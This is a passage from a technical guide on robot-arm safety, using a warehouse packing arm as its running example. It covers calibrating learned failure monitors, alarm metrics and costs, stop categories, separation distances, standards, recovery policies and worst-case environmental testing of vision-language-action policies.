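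Agia states the limit for STAC only for cases without distribution shift. *SAFE*, which trains probes on a policy's internal features, tested cases with a shift by calibrating on some tasks and testing on others. On three of five benchmarks, the probes' false alarm rate exceeded the chosen rate. *Hide-and-Seek in Trajectories* notes that this kind of calibration is standard in the field, although exchangeability then holds only approximately.

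In Xu and colleagues' real-robot tests, thresholds set in familiar conditions flagged nearly every rollout in some new conditions. Their remedy was to recalibrate with successful rollouts from those new conditions. Recalibration was unnecessary in their simulated tests, where a threshold set before the camera was bumped still worked reasonably well afterwards.

Reweighting old rollouts can help if the mix of items changes. If the team calibrated on 90% small cartons and 10% large ones, and the warehouse now handles equal numbers, the team can give the large cartons' scores more weight. Angelopoulos and Bates show that this restores the limit when the change in the mix is known. Reweighting can't help with pouches if the calibration set contains none.

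### SAFECAST: calibrating on deliberate changes

Rajaprakash, Prajapati and colleagues (2026), in *SAFECAST*, try to prepare the monitor for new conditions. They change the scene or the instruction in familiar tasks, run the policy again, and record whether it succeeds. In simulation, they added irrelevant objects and reworded the instructions. On a real Franka arm, they also used cluttered backgrounds, new objects and different arrangements. They discarded simulated training rollouts whose motions were nearly identical to ones they already had.

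These rollouts can be used to train SAFE's probe and to set its time-varying threshold. Rajaprakash and colleagues compared using the changed rollouts for neither purpose (ordinary SAFE), only to train the probe, only to set the threshold, and for both (SAFECAST). The simulated tests used 2,406 LIBERO-Plus rollouts for each of two policies. The real-world tests included new tasks and objects, clutter, and different lighting and starting positions.

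The table gives F1, which combines precision and the share of failures caught, and what the paper calls ROC-AUC. Both are averaged over 30 repetitions and over target false-alarm rates from 10% to 90%.

| Method | π0, simulated | OpenVLA, simulated | π0, real | π0-FAST, real |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always predict failure | 0.53 / 0 | 0.83 / 0 | 0.73 / 0 | 0.77 / 0 |
| SAFE | 0.71 / 0.33 | 0.86 / 0.59 | 0.41 / 0.26 | 0.75 / 0.55 |
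| Changed rollouts in training only | 0.75 / 0.43 | 0.87 / 0.65 | 0.58 / 0.26 | 0.81 / 0.66 |
| Changed rollouts in calibration only | 0.74 / 0.44 | 0.86 / 0.68 | 0.45 / 0.34 | 0.75 / 0.66 |
| SAFECAST (both) | 0.75 / 0.45 | 0.87 / 0.80 | 0.54 / 0.38 | 0.81 / 0.67 |

SAFECAST beat SAFE on both measures in all four settings, though the gain in ROC-AUC for OpenVLA was not statistically significant after correction for multiple tests. But on the real robot with π0, an alarm that always predicts failure had a higher F1 than either.

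### Why a useless alarm can win on F1

F1 is calculated as

F1 = 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN),

where TP is the number of failures caught, FP the number of false alarms and FN the number of failures missed. Successful rollouts that the alarm leaves alone appear nowhere in the formula. If a share p of rollouts fails, always predicting failure scores 2p / (1 + p). A score of 0.73 therefore means that about 58% of the real π0 rollouts failed.

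If 58 of 100 rollouts fail, an alarm that always goes off catches all 58 failures but also interrupts all 42 successes, and its F1 is 0.73. A monitor that catches 35 failures and interrupts 5 successes has a lower F1, 0.71, even though it lets the robot finish 37 successful rollouts and 35 of its 40 alarms are correct. When most rollouts fail, F1 is a poor measure of an alarm's usefulness, so a buyer should ask for the false-alarm rate and the miss rate separately.

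SAFECAST's result is weak even allowing for the limits of F1. With a target false-alarm rate of 5%, SAFE's F1 for the real π0 policy was 0.15 and SAFECAST's was 0.24. Unless their alarms were less accurate than random ones, those scores mean that SAFE caught roughly 8% of failures and SAFECAST roughly 15%, so either would miss most of the failures in a warehouse.

At the same 5% target, adding rollouts from changed scenes to calibration alone lowered F1 slightly in all four settings, probably because successes in those scenes have higher scores, which raise the threshold. A higher threshold prevents some false alarms but misses more failures. Adding the same rollouts to training alone raised F1 in all four settings, so it may help more to train a score that separates success from failure in the new conditions.

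The ROC-AUC values below 0.5 are not worse than guessing, because they cover only part of the ROC curve. The full curve plots the share of failures caught against the false-alarm rate for every threshold, from no alarms to an alarm in every rollout. Rajaprakash and colleagues measured the area only between their 10% and 90% targets. If a monitor's actual false-alarm rate rose from 10% to 50% over that range while its catch rate rose from 30% to 80%, its area would be only 0.22, even though it did better than chance throughout. Always predicting failure scores 0 on this measure and 0.5 on the standard one. The values are therefore not comparable with the AUROC figures for other monitors, and a larger area may partly reflect a wider range of false-alarm rates.

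A probe trained in simulation and calibrated on real-robot rollouts recorded under changed conditions had an F1 of 0.52, against 0.48 for one that used only real data. That approach would help the packing arm's team if it has few recorded failures from the real robot. But adding more kinds of change, including warm, dim light and near darkness, generally gave worse results than using only extra objects and reworded instructions. Collecting every change the team can think of is therefore not a safe substitute for testing the changes it expects.

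Rajaprakash and colleagues say that their method does not restore the formal limit under arbitrary shifts. A mixed calibration set would restore it only if the warehouse had the same mix of conditions. The packing team can avoid predicting the mix by calibrating separately on pouches under evening light, because it can identify those conditions in advance from its stock records and light sensor.

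### When most alarms are false

When failures are rare, most alarms can be false even if the monitor is well calibrated. For example, if 20 of every 1,000 picks would fail, a monitor that catches 80% of failures with a 5% false-alarm rate would raise 16 true alarms and 49 false ones.

| | Alarm | No alarm |
|---|---|---|
| Would fail (20) | 16 | 4 |
| Would succeed (980) | 49 | 931 |

Only 16 of the 65 alarms are justified, about one in four. The monitor raises false alarms on 5% of the 980 good picks, which gives 49, and true alarms on 80% of the 20 bad picks, which gives 16. If 100 picks in 1,000 would fail, the same monitor would give 80 true alarms and 45 false ones, and nearly two-thirds would be justified.

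Alarms can therefore become less believable as the policy improves, and staff who find nothing wrong three times out of four may begin restarting the arm without looking. For half the alarms to be justified at a 2% failure rate, the false-alarm rate would have to fall to about 1.6% without reducing the share of failures caught.

Overall accuracy would be a bad way to choose between monitors here, because a monitor that never raised the alarm would be correct in 980 of 1,000 picks, while this one is correct in 947.

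### Choosing a threshold by cost

Whether 49 needless stops are worth 16 prevented failures depends on what each costs. Let S be the cost of a stop and H the cost of a failure that the alarm misses. If stops come in time to prevent the harm, the total cost for a batch of picks is

S × (true alarms + false alarms) + H × missed failures.

The packing team can apply this formula to recordings in which the alarm did not stop the arm, trying any threshold on the same scores. The example below compares three thresholds for the 1,000 picks, using illustrative numbers. A stop costs $1 of a worker's time. A split pouch of rice costs $5, and a split pouch of cooking oil costs $100 because staff have to clean the conveyor.

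| Threshold | Failures caught | Failures missed | False alarms | Cost with rice | Cost with oil |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | 10 | 10 | 10 | $70 | $1,020 |
| Medium | 16 | 4 | 49 | $85 | $465 |
| Low | 19 | 1 | 196 | $220 | $315 |

The high threshold is cheapest for rice and the low one for oil. Moving from medium to low prevents three more failures but adds 150 stops, so this saves money only if a failure costs more than 50 times as much as a stop. Without an alarm, failures would cost $100 for rice and $2,000 for oil.

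Some harms should not go into this calculation. The operating envelope already requires the arm to stop for corrosive goods, whatever the score. For injuries, the team should first set a limit on missed failures and then choose the cheapest threshold that meets it. According to *Learning Robot Safety from Sparse Human Feedback using Conformal Prediction* (2025), the chance that a rollout becomes unsafe without a warning is at most the miss rate multiplied by the share of rollouts that become unsafe. If that share is 2% and the team will accept one unwarned case in 1,000 picks, the miss rate can be no higher than 5%.

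### When to recalibrate

A threshold is valid only for the policy, monitor and conditions it was calibrated for. The team should recalibrate after retraining the policy, because its motions and internal features may change even if its success rate doesn't. It should also recalibrate after changing the monitor, moving a camera, replacing lamps or introducing a new kind of packaging. *Foundational World Models Accurately Detect Bimanual Manipulator Failures* (2026) adds hardware wear, sensor drift and changes in operator behaviour to this list, which happen too gradually to trigger a recalibration by themselves.

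For gradual changes, Angelopoulos and Bates suggest calibrating on a rolling window of recent examples. A short window follows the changes more closely but makes the threshold less stable. If the arm slowly becomes clumsier, its clumsy rollouts will enter the window and count as normal. And if the team uses only rollouts that the alarm did not stop, it leaves out the highest-scoring ones that would have succeeded, and the threshold falls with each recalibration. To prevent this fall, the team can run some harmless items, such as the pouches of rice, with the alarm recording but not stopping the arm.

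Those runs also show when the threshold has stopped working. A false-alarm rate of 8% could be due to chance in the original 99 rollouts, but a steady 15% would suggest that conditions have changed. Regardless of that rate, the envelope should keep sending the glossy pouches to a person until the team has at least 19 clean successes with them under the evening lamps, because with fewer it has no basis for a 5% threshold.

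## Stopping the arm and choosing what comes next

A threshold determines only when the alarm goes off. An arm that moves at 1 metre per second, reacts in 0.1 seconds and brakes evenly over another 0.4 seconds travels about 30 centimetres after the alarm. It may stop with a pouch hanging over somebody's hand, or with the gripper pressing on the hand. The packing team therefore has to decide how to stop the arm, how much room to leave for the stop, and what should happen afterwards.

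### Stop categories

IEC 60204-1, the international standard for the electrical equipment of machines, defines three stop categories. They differ in when the motors lose power.

- **Category 0:** power goes off immediately, and the brakes stop the arm.
- **Category 1:** the motors slow the arm in a controlled way, and power goes off once it is still.
- **Category 2:** the motors slow the arm in the same way, then stay on and hold it in position.

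Universal Robots' *Glossary* says that in a category 0 stop, every joint brakes as fast as it can, so the arm may leave its programmed path. A category 1 stop keeps it on the path. For the packing arm, that path is the rest of the policy's current chunk, which may be the motion that raised the alarm. The team should therefore check which path its controller follows while braking. Rainbow Robotics' *Stop Category* gives another reason to avoid category 0 stops, which is that they wear out the joint brakes. After a category 0 or 1 stop, staff have to restart the robot.

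ISO 10218, the international safety standard for industrial robots, distinguishes emergency, protective and normal stops by what triggers them. A person triggers an emergency stop by pressing a button. A safeguard, such as a floor scanner or a light curtain, triggers a protective stop automatically. A normal stop is an ordinary command from the control software, and a learned monitor would usually trigger this kind. On ABB's robots, staff can set both emergency and protective stops to category 0 or 1, according to the manual section *Robot stopping functions*.

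Manufacturers disagree about category 2 stops. The sensor maker wenglor's *Stop Category* rules them out for stopping in a dangerous situation, while Rainbow Robotics offers them as a safety function. The risk is that the motors still have power and can move. ISO 10218 lists monitored standstill as a remedy, in which a safety circuit checks that the joints stay still and cuts the power if they don't.

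The conveyor has to stop too. Otherwise it will carry the next pouch into the motionless arm.

### Brakes and grippers

Most robot arms have spring-loaded brakes that an electric current holds open. When the power fails, the springs close the brakes and lock the arm in place. A motor without such a brake coasts to a halt, and Schneider Electric's *Definitions*, a help page for its motor drives, warns staff to stay out of the area until the motor has stopped.

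The arm's brakes do not act on the gripper, so whether it keeps hold of an item when power is cut depends on its design. Spring-closed jaws keep their grip, and screw-driven jaws usually stay in place. An electromagnet drops its load at once. A suction cup lets go as air leaks in, unless a valve or reservoir preserves the vacuum for a while.

When the power fails, it is better for the gripper to hold on if a falling item could hurt someone or split open, but to let go if its jaws have closed on somebody's fingers. One gripper can't default to both, so the team has to choose one and provide a manual release for the other case. The team can test the default by unplugging the arm while it holds a 1.2-kilogram item, the heaviest it may attempt, and measuring how far the item slips in ten minutes.

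### When cutting the power does harm

A person trapped by a robot arm stays trapped if the arm's brakes lock. At the Australian fertiliser factory, cutting the power once the arm had trapped the operator would not have moved it away. ISO 10218 has a section on moving a robot without drive power in such cases. Staff need to practise this, because an arm may drop under its own weight when they release its brakes by hand.

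Stopping while holding a load is a milder version of the problem. If an arm loses power while holding 20 kilograms above a walkway, the load hangs from the gripper until someone arrives.

Legged robots are the extreme case. In *Toward Certified Functional Safety for Industrial Humanoid Robots* (2026), Ding, Cui and colleagues describe a pick-and-place cell they built at Siemens around a Unitree G1, a humanoid that falls over if it loses power while walking. Its only safe state is standing still and balancing, which requires working motors and software. The team fitted the cell with a light curtain, an emergency stop and a safety controller, all of types that engineers can certify by established methods. But the stop command ends at the robot's own computer, which is not safety-rated, so the team does not claim that the whole chain can be certified.

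For an arm bolted to the floor, designers can replace an immediate power cut with one of three motions.

- **Hold:** the arm stays where it is under power. This suits a light, secure load with nobody beneath it.
- **Lower:** the arm sets the load down slowly and lets go. This suits a heavy or leaking load, and it was the less harmful choice for the drain cleaner above a worker's forearm.
- **Retreat:** the arm backs out along the path it came by, which was clear a moment earlier. This suits an arm that is pressing on something, unless the gripper is still holding an item that has snagged.

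An engineer should program these motions and test them with every kind of item, because a policy that has just failed is a poor choice for controlling the recovery. These motions all need power and a working controller. If the controller fails, only a category 0 stop remains, and the layout of the cell has to make that stop harmless, for example by keeping loads away from places where people stand.

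### How much room a stop needs

A person can keep walking towards an arm while it brakes. The separation distance is the gap at which a stop must begin so that the arm is still before the two can meet. *Distributed Virtual Model Control for Scalable Human-Robot Collaboration in Shared Workspace* (2026) applies the formula from ISO/TS 15066, a 2016 specification for robots that work near people:

S = v_h(T_r + T_s) + v_r T_r + ½ v_r T_s + C + Z_d + Z_r.

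Here v_h is the person's speed and v_r the robot's. T_r is the time from detection to the start of braking, and T_s is the braking time. The first term is how far the person walks during T_r and T_s, the second is how far the robot moves before it brakes, and the third is how far it moves while braking at a constant rate. C allows for how far a hand can reach into the detection zone before the sensor detects it, and the two Z terms allow for errors in locating the person and the robot.

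If a person and an arm approach each other at 1.6 and 1 metres per second, and the arm takes 0.1 seconds to react and 0.4 seconds to brake, the person covers 0.8 metres before the arm stops. The arm covers 0.1 metres before braking and 0.2 metres while braking. With 0.2 metres for all the allowances, the required separation is 1.3 metres. Each second of delay adds 2.6 metres because both keep moving, so relying on a monitor that takes one second longer raises the separation to 3.9 metres. With Guardian's 4.3-second checks, it would be about 12.5 metres.

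The formula gives only the distance needed to avoid contact. The packing team's harm limits also require 50 centimetres between the arm and any person, so the stop has to begin at 1.8 metres.

A slower arm needs much less room. At 25 centimetres per second and the same braking rate, the packing arm stops in 0.1 seconds, and the required distance, before adding the 50 centimetres, falls from 1.3 metres to 0.56. *Data-Driven Configuration of Protective Separation Zones in Collaborative Robot Cells* (2026) describes a common way to use this, in which a laser scanner monitors an outer warning field and an inner protective field. The arm slows in proportion to how far a person has crossed the warning field, and stops if the person enters the protective field. For example, with boundaries at 3 metres and 1 metre, the arm would run at half speed when a person is 2 metres away.

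The result of the formula above depends heavily on its inputs. The researchers who applied it got only 0.35 metres for a small arm moving at 0.3 metres per second, but they assumed that people in their small workspace would approach at 0.8 metres per second. At 1.6 metres per second, the result would be 0.53 metres. Heat, payload, wear and dirty sensors can also change the real braking and reaction times. *Towards Trustworthy Physical Intelligence* (2026) works through a case where the calculated requirement is 1.90 metres, so a robot 2.0 metres from a person seems to have 10 centimetres to spare, but these changes leave it 86 centimetres too close.

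Comparing the current gap with a fixed minimum can also mislead. *Embedding ISO 10218 Safety Compliance in Robots via Control Barrier Functions* (2026) points out that the gap may shrink much further while the arm brakes. Its controller predicts the smallest gap over the whole stop and limits the arm's motion accordingly.

### Which layer may protect people

VLA-FAIL needs only a few milliseconds per chunk, so delay alone does not rule out learned monitors. The larger problem is that nobody can say how often a learned monitor will miss a person or object absent from its training data.

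Ding and colleagues cite figures for a conventional Siemens emergency-stop system. Its detection and decision stages together have about 6 × 10⁻⁹ dangerous failures per hour, or one in roughly 170 million hours. EqC, one of the better learned monitors, missed 22% of failed rollouts in simulation. The Siemens figure covers equipment faults, while EqC's covers wrong judgements by equipment that works. An engineer can use the Siemens figure in a safety calculation for a new site, but EqC's miss rate may change when a new supplier's packaging is introduced.

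| Layer | May protect people | May protect goods and the task |
|---|---|---|
| Fences, floor scanner, light curtain | Yes | Yes |
| Speed and force limits in a safety-rated controller | Yes | Yes |
| Emergency-stop button | Only as a backup | Yes |
| Learned monitor, such as VLA-FAIL | No | Yes |
| Vision-language model that inspects the box | No | Yes |

The button is only a backup because somebody has to see the danger and press it in time. The learned layers can still reduce injuries, and there is no reason to switch them off when people are near, but the team can't use them to justify shrinking the scanner's protective field. Ding and colleagues followed this principle with their humanoid. Its onboard laser sensor halts it in front of obstacles, but they left that sensor out of their safety argument.

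### The standards in late 2026

In February 2025, ISO published a new edition of ISO 10218-1, which covers the robot itself (ISO, 2025). Its companion, ISO 10218-2, covers the complete installation, including the items it handles. ISO 10218-2 now includes most of the requirements of ISO/TS 15066 and covers the separation distance in a binding annex, Annex L (ISO, 2025). A team setting a real scanner should take its values from that annex.

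Safety engineers rate the reliability of a safety function from performance level a to e, with e the highest. According to SICK's *More safety for humans and machines*, the old edition often required level d for every function, while the new edition sets a level for each function according to its risk. IBF Solutions, a machine safety consultancy, explains that very weak robots now form their own class and usually need only level b. Most industrial arms belong to the other class, which has the usual higher requirements. Hartmann, Hamříková and colleagues (2026) point out in *Evolution of Safety Requirements in Industrial Robotics* that manufacturers must also consider foreseeable misuse.

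ISO 10218-2 applies to the packing arm because warehouses count as industrial environments. But the standard does not cover the hazards of loads that are dangerous in themselves, such as acids and bases. Many drain cleaners are strong bases, so meeting the standard would not show that the arm can handle them safely. This is another reason to keep drain cleaners in the "always stop" column.

Balancing robots have no finished standard. BSI, the British standards body, says one is needed because ISO 10218 does not address the risks of a robot that moves around, and the standard for driverless trucks excludes robots that must balance. By June 2026, ISO had started consultation on a committee draft of ISO 25785-1, which covers legged and wheeled robots that could become unstable without power. The draft covers only workplaces closed to the public, and a second part on installation is to follow.

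The EU's Machinery Regulation of 2023 is due to apply from 20 January 2027. It requires an independent body to assess safety components with "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour" that use machine learning, as well as machinery with a built-in system of this kind that performs a safety function. The wording leaves it unclear whether this covers a network that stops learning before it goes into use. The packing team can avoid the question by relying on conventional equipment to protect people and using its learned monitor only to protect goods.

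### Should the robot try again?

Once the arm is still and nobody is in danger, the robot can stay stopped, retry, switch to a prepared fallback or call a person. Retrying takes the least effort when it works.

Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *LIBERO-Recover*, measured how often robot policies can still finish a task after going wrong. They ran six policies on LIBERO's simulated tasks, collected 2,178 situations in which a policy had gone wrong by itself, and tested policies from those points. Every policy's success rate fell by more than half. OpenVLA-OFT, for instance, completed 97.1% of the ordinary tasks but averaged between 16% and 33% from failed states, depending on the group of tasks. Some of this drop is expected, because the researchers selected situations in which a policy had already failed.

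They sorted the situations by what recovery would require. The success rates below are averages of their published results, weighted equally across policies and task groups. The examples come from the packing arm.

| What recovery requires | Example | Average success |
|---|---|---|
| Repeating the motion | The gripper closed beside a carton that has not moved | 33% |
| Adapting the motion | The carton has turned slightly | 22% |
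| Restoring the object first | The carton has tipped over and needs to stand up again | 14% |
| Clearing something else out of the way | Another carton has fallen across the shipping box | 3% |

The averages are rough. Six of the non-zero scores for π0 and OpenVLA-OFT are identical to the decimal, which looks like a copying error, and a few policies did better on a harder level than on an easier one. Overall, the results still clearly show that policies can sometimes correct a motion but seldom put the scene back in order.

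Liu and colleagues found that policies without the skill to recover often repeat the failed motion, with increasingly serious consequences. They also found that recovery worked better with short action chunks than with long ones, and that giving the policy the first image of the attempt helped, presumably because it could compare the scene with how it should look.

Training on recoveries helped only a little. Adding 3,184 recoveries recorded by human operators to the training data raised the recovery rate of one policy, GR00T N1.5, from 17.8% to 21.2%. OpenVLA-OFT also recovered more often from failed states, but it got no better at rescuing its own attempts, as its success on ordinary LIBERO tasks slipped from 97.1% to 96.6%.

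### Corrections from a second model

In *FailSafe*, Lin, Duan and colleagues (2025) trained a separate vision-language model to handle recovery. They took successful simulated attempts and disturbed one stage of each by shifting the gripper, rotating it or freezing the arm. When an attempt then failed, they searched for a corrective motion and replayed the attempt with it. They kept the failure and its correction as a training pair only if the task succeeded, which produced about 131,000 pairs.

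Every ten steps, the trained model takes over from the policy, checks for trouble and moves the arm if necessary. Across three tasks with cubes, the average success rate rose from 14.7% to 37.3% for OpenVLA, from 90.7% to 98.7% for OpenVLA-OFT and from 78.7% to 82.7% for π0-FAST. With 75 attempts per policy, the gain for π0-FAST, the smallest of the three, was only three extra successes. The model also helped with a sphere and a charger that were not in its training.

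FailSafe corrects motions, but Lin and colleagues acknowledge that it does not yet handle errors that involve the object itself, so it covers roughly the upper half of the table above. It might reposition a gripper that is a centimetre off, but it has not been trained to handle a pouch whose contents have slid to one end.

### Acting before recovery becomes impossible

A safety filter intervenes earlier, while a way out still exists. Let ℓ(s) measure how far the robot's state s is from breaking a limit, with negative values once it has broken one. The filter needs to know

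V(s) = max over all ways of acting from s, of the lowest ℓ reached from then on.

If V(s) is negative, every course of action ends in a violation, even if nothing has gone wrong yet. Suppose the packing arm is moving at 1 metre per second towards a steel post and needs 20 centimetres to stop. When it is 15 centimetres from the post, ℓ is still positive because the arm has not touched anything, but V is already negative. The filter has to act before V becomes negative.

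Computing V exactly is impractical for a robot that works from camera images, so researchers train a network to estimate it. In *Towards General Language-Conditioned Latent Safety Filters* (2026), this network is called the critic, and its inputs are the current observation, the planned motion and a rule in ordinary words. If the critic predicts that the motion would break the rule, the filter switches control to a second policy, trained to stay as safe as possible. Developers normally have to redesign or retrain a filter when the rule changes, and the paper explores whether one filter can work for many rules.

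For the packing arm, a filter could prevent fast swings with a soft load. But its critic and second policy are both learned from data, so a glossy pouch can cause errors in the critic's estimate of danger and in the second policy's recovery actions. The filter therefore belongs with the learned monitors, among the layers that protect goods.

### Calling a person

Some failures require human help. In *On-Demand Human Assistance for Task Continuation under Physical Action Failures*, Hasegawa, Taniguchi and colleagues (2026) tested two robots that had to collect six pieces of litter within 25 minutes, in trials with 12 participants. Without help, the robots collected nothing, typically because the arm did not detect that it had dropped an item and kept searching for it. They collected 1.6 pieces on average when they could call for help and 2.7 when participants steered them throughout, but this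 difference was not statistically significant.

After each rescue, the operator reported what had changed so that the language model planning the task would not rely on outdated information about the room. Likewise, after a worker removes a pouch, the packing arm should discard its old action chunk and start again from a new image.

Participants also made mistakes when they helped. Some typed instructions when the robot needed them to take over the controls, and operating errors led to collisions between the two robots. The arm's speed and force limits should therefore stay on while a person steers it.

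A robot that asks for help too often tires the people supervising it. In *Learning When a Robot Should Ask For Help*, Jiang, Paris and colleagues (2026) trained a four-legged robot's alert system to call when the robot was unlikely to make progress alone and a person was likely to be able to help. Twenty participants supervised the robot outdoors while also checking photographs. A simpler system, which called whenever the robot had been stuck or had explored nothing new for some seconds, raised 17 alerts per ten-minute session, and the robot explored 596 square metres. With the trained system, there were 10.7 alerts and the robot explored 678 square metres. Participants also reported the lowest workload with the trained system, but 37% of its alerts led to no useful intervention.

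Whether human intervention helps depends on who intervenes. In *Influence of Operator Expertise on Robot Supervision and Intervention*, Jiang, Sikka and colleagues (2026) let 27 people watch a simulated robot explore tunnels and intervene once in each of four scenarios. Novices stepped in earlier than experienced operators, often before the robot had time to free itself. Their interventions did not significantly improve on leaving the robot alone, and some reduced the area it explored. Yet novices rated their confidence at 7.0 out of 10, about the same as the experienced operators' 6.8. In one scenario, the robot did better alone than with help from any group.

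Both studies concern robots that drive or walk through unfamiliar places, and only five of the 27 operators were experienced. Operators can also judge a pouch on a conveyor more easily than a tunnel. The findings still suggest that the packing team should train the people who answer the calls, and that each call should include what the arm is holding and what went wrong.

### A rule for the packing arm

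The team can turn all this into four checks, which the control software makes in order after every stop.

1. If a person is in the protective field, the arm has broken a harm limit, or the item is in the "always stop" column, the arm stays stopped until a worker has checked the scene and reset it.
2. If the arm is holding an item insecurely and the space below is clear, it lowers the item, lets go, retreats and calls a person.
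3. If the item is undamaged, free of the gripper and still within the operating envelope, the arm may retry once, provided that the expected saving exceeds the expected damage.
4. In every other case, it stays stopped and calls a person.

The third check needs some arithmetic. Let C be the cost of a call, H the cost of damage, p the chance that a retry succeeds and q the chance that it does damage. Calling at once costs C. Retrying costs (1 − p)C + qH on average, because a failed retry ends in a call anyway. Retrying is therefore cheaper if

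pC > qH.

Suppose the costs are those used for the alarm threshold ($1 for a worker's time, $5 for split rice, $100 for split oil), and a first retry has a 50% chance of success and a 5% chance of splitting the pouch. With rice, a retry saves an expected $0.50 of the worker's time and causes an expected $0.25 of damage, so the arm should retry. With cooking oil, the expected damage is $5, so the arm should call a worker. If a second retry with rice has only a 20% chance of success and a 10% chance of a split, the expected saving falls to $0.20 and the expected damage rises to $0.50, so the rule allows only one retry. These numbers are illustrative, and the team can measure its own p and q in the trials with rice.

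A matte pouch of rice under the bright daytime lamps is outside the "succeed" column only because it is soft, so the envelope lets the arm try. If the gripper closes on nothing and the pouch has not moved, the arm opens its fingers, backs away, takes a new image and tries once more. If the fingers have pinched loose film and the pouch hangs at an angle, the arm stops the conveyor, sets the pouch down and calls for help. If the pouch has come to rest half inside the shipping box, with its weight over the edge, the arm leaves it alone and calls for help, because policies almost never recover from this kind of scene.

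The evening's glossy pouches still go straight to a person. The team should log each time this happens, because it counts as human help in the robot's results.

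## Designing worst-case tests

A badly placed lamp could make the packing arm burst many pouches, and ordinary trials might never reveal the problem. If 2% of the possible lamp positions cause it, a team that tries 50 positions at random has a 36% chance of missing them all. A worst-case test uses earlier results to choose which conditions to try next, in order to find those in which the robot does worst. Roboticists often call this red teaming, after the military exercise in which one team plays the enemy.

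The work has six steps.

1. Choose the factors to vary, such as the position of a lamp.
2. Limit each factor to values that can occur on site.
3. Define a score that rises as the robot does worse.
4. Choose a method for finding conditions with high scores.
5. Repeat the worst conditions on the real arm.
6. Fix the weakness, then search again.

### Eva-VLA: searching for bad light

Liu, Ruan and colleagues (2025), in *Eva-VLA*, searched LIBERO's simulated tasks for three kinds of trouble: rotated objects, difficult light, and distracting pictures, such as barcodes, on the table. They describe a light with four numbers: the position (x, y) of its centre, its radius σ and its intensity I. The brightness at a point z is

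L(z) = I · exp(−‖z − (x, y)‖² / 2σ²).

If the radius is 20 centimetres, a point 20 centimetres from the centre gets 61% of the full intensity, and a point 40 centimetres away gets 14%.

A score that counted only failures would give the search little guidance, because many lamp settings would tie at zero. Liu and colleagues therefore also reward settings that change the robot's motions:

score = −Σ cos(A_normal, A_changed) + λ · (1 if the task fails, otherwise 0).

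A_normal and A_changed are the motions the policy chooses at the same step under normal and changed conditions. The cosine is 1 if they point the same way and −1 if they are opposite, and the sum runs over all steps. A robot can often complete a task by a different route, so changed motions do not prove it failed. The weight λ is large, which puts real failures at the top of the ranking.

The search for high scores used CMA-ES (covariance matrix adaptation evolution strategy), which needs only the scores and so works on a policy whose internals are hidden.

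1. Start with a guess at the four numbers and a spread around each.
2. Draw ten lamp settings at random from a bell curve with that centre and spread.
3. Run the robot under each setting and calculate the scores.
4. Move the centre of the bell curve towards the settings with the highest scores.
5. Stretch the curve in the directions where those settings lay. If small lights cause trouble only when they are intense, later draws will tend to combine the two.
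6. Widen the spread if the centre keeps moving the same way, narrow it if the centre moves back and forth, and return to step 2.

Liu and colleagues ran 50 rounds of ten samples each, and failure rates levelled off after about 40 rounds. The table gives average failure rates for OpenVLA (2024) and the newer π0.5.

| Policy | Change | Normal conditions | Random changes | Searched changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
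| OpenVLA | Object rotation | 23.5% | 56% | 83% |
| OpenVLA | Light | 23.5% | 38% | 63% |
| OpenVLA | Pictures on the table | 23.5% | 33% | 71% |
| π0.5 | Object rotation | 4% | 35% | 86% |
| π0.5 | Light | 4% | 5% | 12% |
| π0.5 | Pictures on the table | 4% | 12% | 46% |

π0.5 looks much safer than OpenVLA with random rotations but does slightly worse with searched ones. The worst conditions seem to occupy a small part of the range. On one group of tasks, π0.5 failed in 98% of attempts with the searched rotations, but in only 18% when the researchers widened the spread around them tenfold.

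The search deliberately concentrates on bad conditions, so its failure rate doesn't predict how often the robot will fail at work. The 12% failure rate for light is still encouraging for the packing team if the team's policy resembles π0.5. But the formula describes one smooth patch of light and leaves out motion blur and the glints that move across glossy film as a pouch swings.

### Keeping the search within what can happen

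A search without limits will soon find obvious failures, such as the arm failing in total darkness. Liu and colleagues excluded light that would completely overexpose or underexpose the image, but they allowed objects to take any orientation, to cover accidents such as a knocked-over cup. Some orientations may make a task impossible for any robot, so part of the 86% may be due to the scenes rather than the policy.

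*Red-Teaming of Vision-Language-Action Models via Quality Diversity Environment Generation* (Zhao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) presents Q-DEG, a method that varies 25 numbers at once, including the positions of the objects, the camera and the lamp. Some changes make the instruction false, for example by moving "the bowl next to the plate" across the table. A program then shifts the objects by the smallest amount that makes the instruction true again. The search also penalises changes that need this correction.

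The second safeguard is to run the policy four times in each scene and score the scene zero if all four attempts fail. A scene with three failures and one success scores 0.75, and the success proves that the task is possible. But this rule also discards scenes where the task is possible and the policy always fails, which the packing team would want to know about. The team can check those scenes by having a person steer the arm, and keep the ones where the person can pack the pouch.

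Limits that are too wide can waste the whole test. Zhao and colleagues drew scenes evenly from the full permitted range and ran 3,200 attempts with the policy π0-FAST. The policy failed so consistently that no scene had both failures and successes. The packing team's operating envelope already has narrower limits.

Zhao and colleagues also found that plain CMA-ES tends to return many versions of the same few failures. Q-DEG sorts scenes into a grid according to the policy's internal features at the start of an attempt and keeps the worst scenes found in each cell, so a moderately bad scene in an empty cell counts as progress. This produced a wider variety of failures for all three policies tested, and a larger number of failures for π0.5.

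### Geometric Red-Teaming: changing an object's shape

*Geometric Red-Teaming for Robotic Manipulation* (Goel, Wang et al., 2025) describes a search for small changes in an object's shape that make a robot fail. The search starts with a digital model of the object's surface, made of triangles. The program moves some points on the surface, called handles, while keeping others, called anchors, fixed. It bends the surface between them smoothly, so the result still looks like a bottle or a plug.

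The search looks for the set of pulls θ that gives the lowest success rate:

minimise J(π, D_θ(M)), with D_θ(M) in the set of plausible shapes.

M is the original shape, D_θ(M) is the deformed shape, and J is the success rate of policy π in simulation. A person or a vision-language model first chooses the handles. In each round, the program creates a batch of shapes, tests each from several starting positions, and copies the ones that cause the most failures. It then changes a random selection of handles on each copy, so it can adjust one edge without undoing everything else.

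Goel and colleagues tested a grasp-planning program on 22 household objects. The shapes their search found cut the program's success rate by an average of 76% relative to the original objects. Random pulls on the same handles cut it by 65%, so the search added less here than in Eva-VLA. When the handles' average movement was limited, the reduction was still 58%.

The researchers then 3D-printed some of the shapes. A real arm plugged in an ordinary USB connector in 90% of attempts, but its success rate was 22.5% with one deformed connector and 55% with another, in 40 attempts each. In simulation, the rates had been 25% and 45%. In a separate grasping test with 20 attempts per shape, success fell from 80% to 30% for a mustard bottle and from 90% to 35% for a screwdriver.

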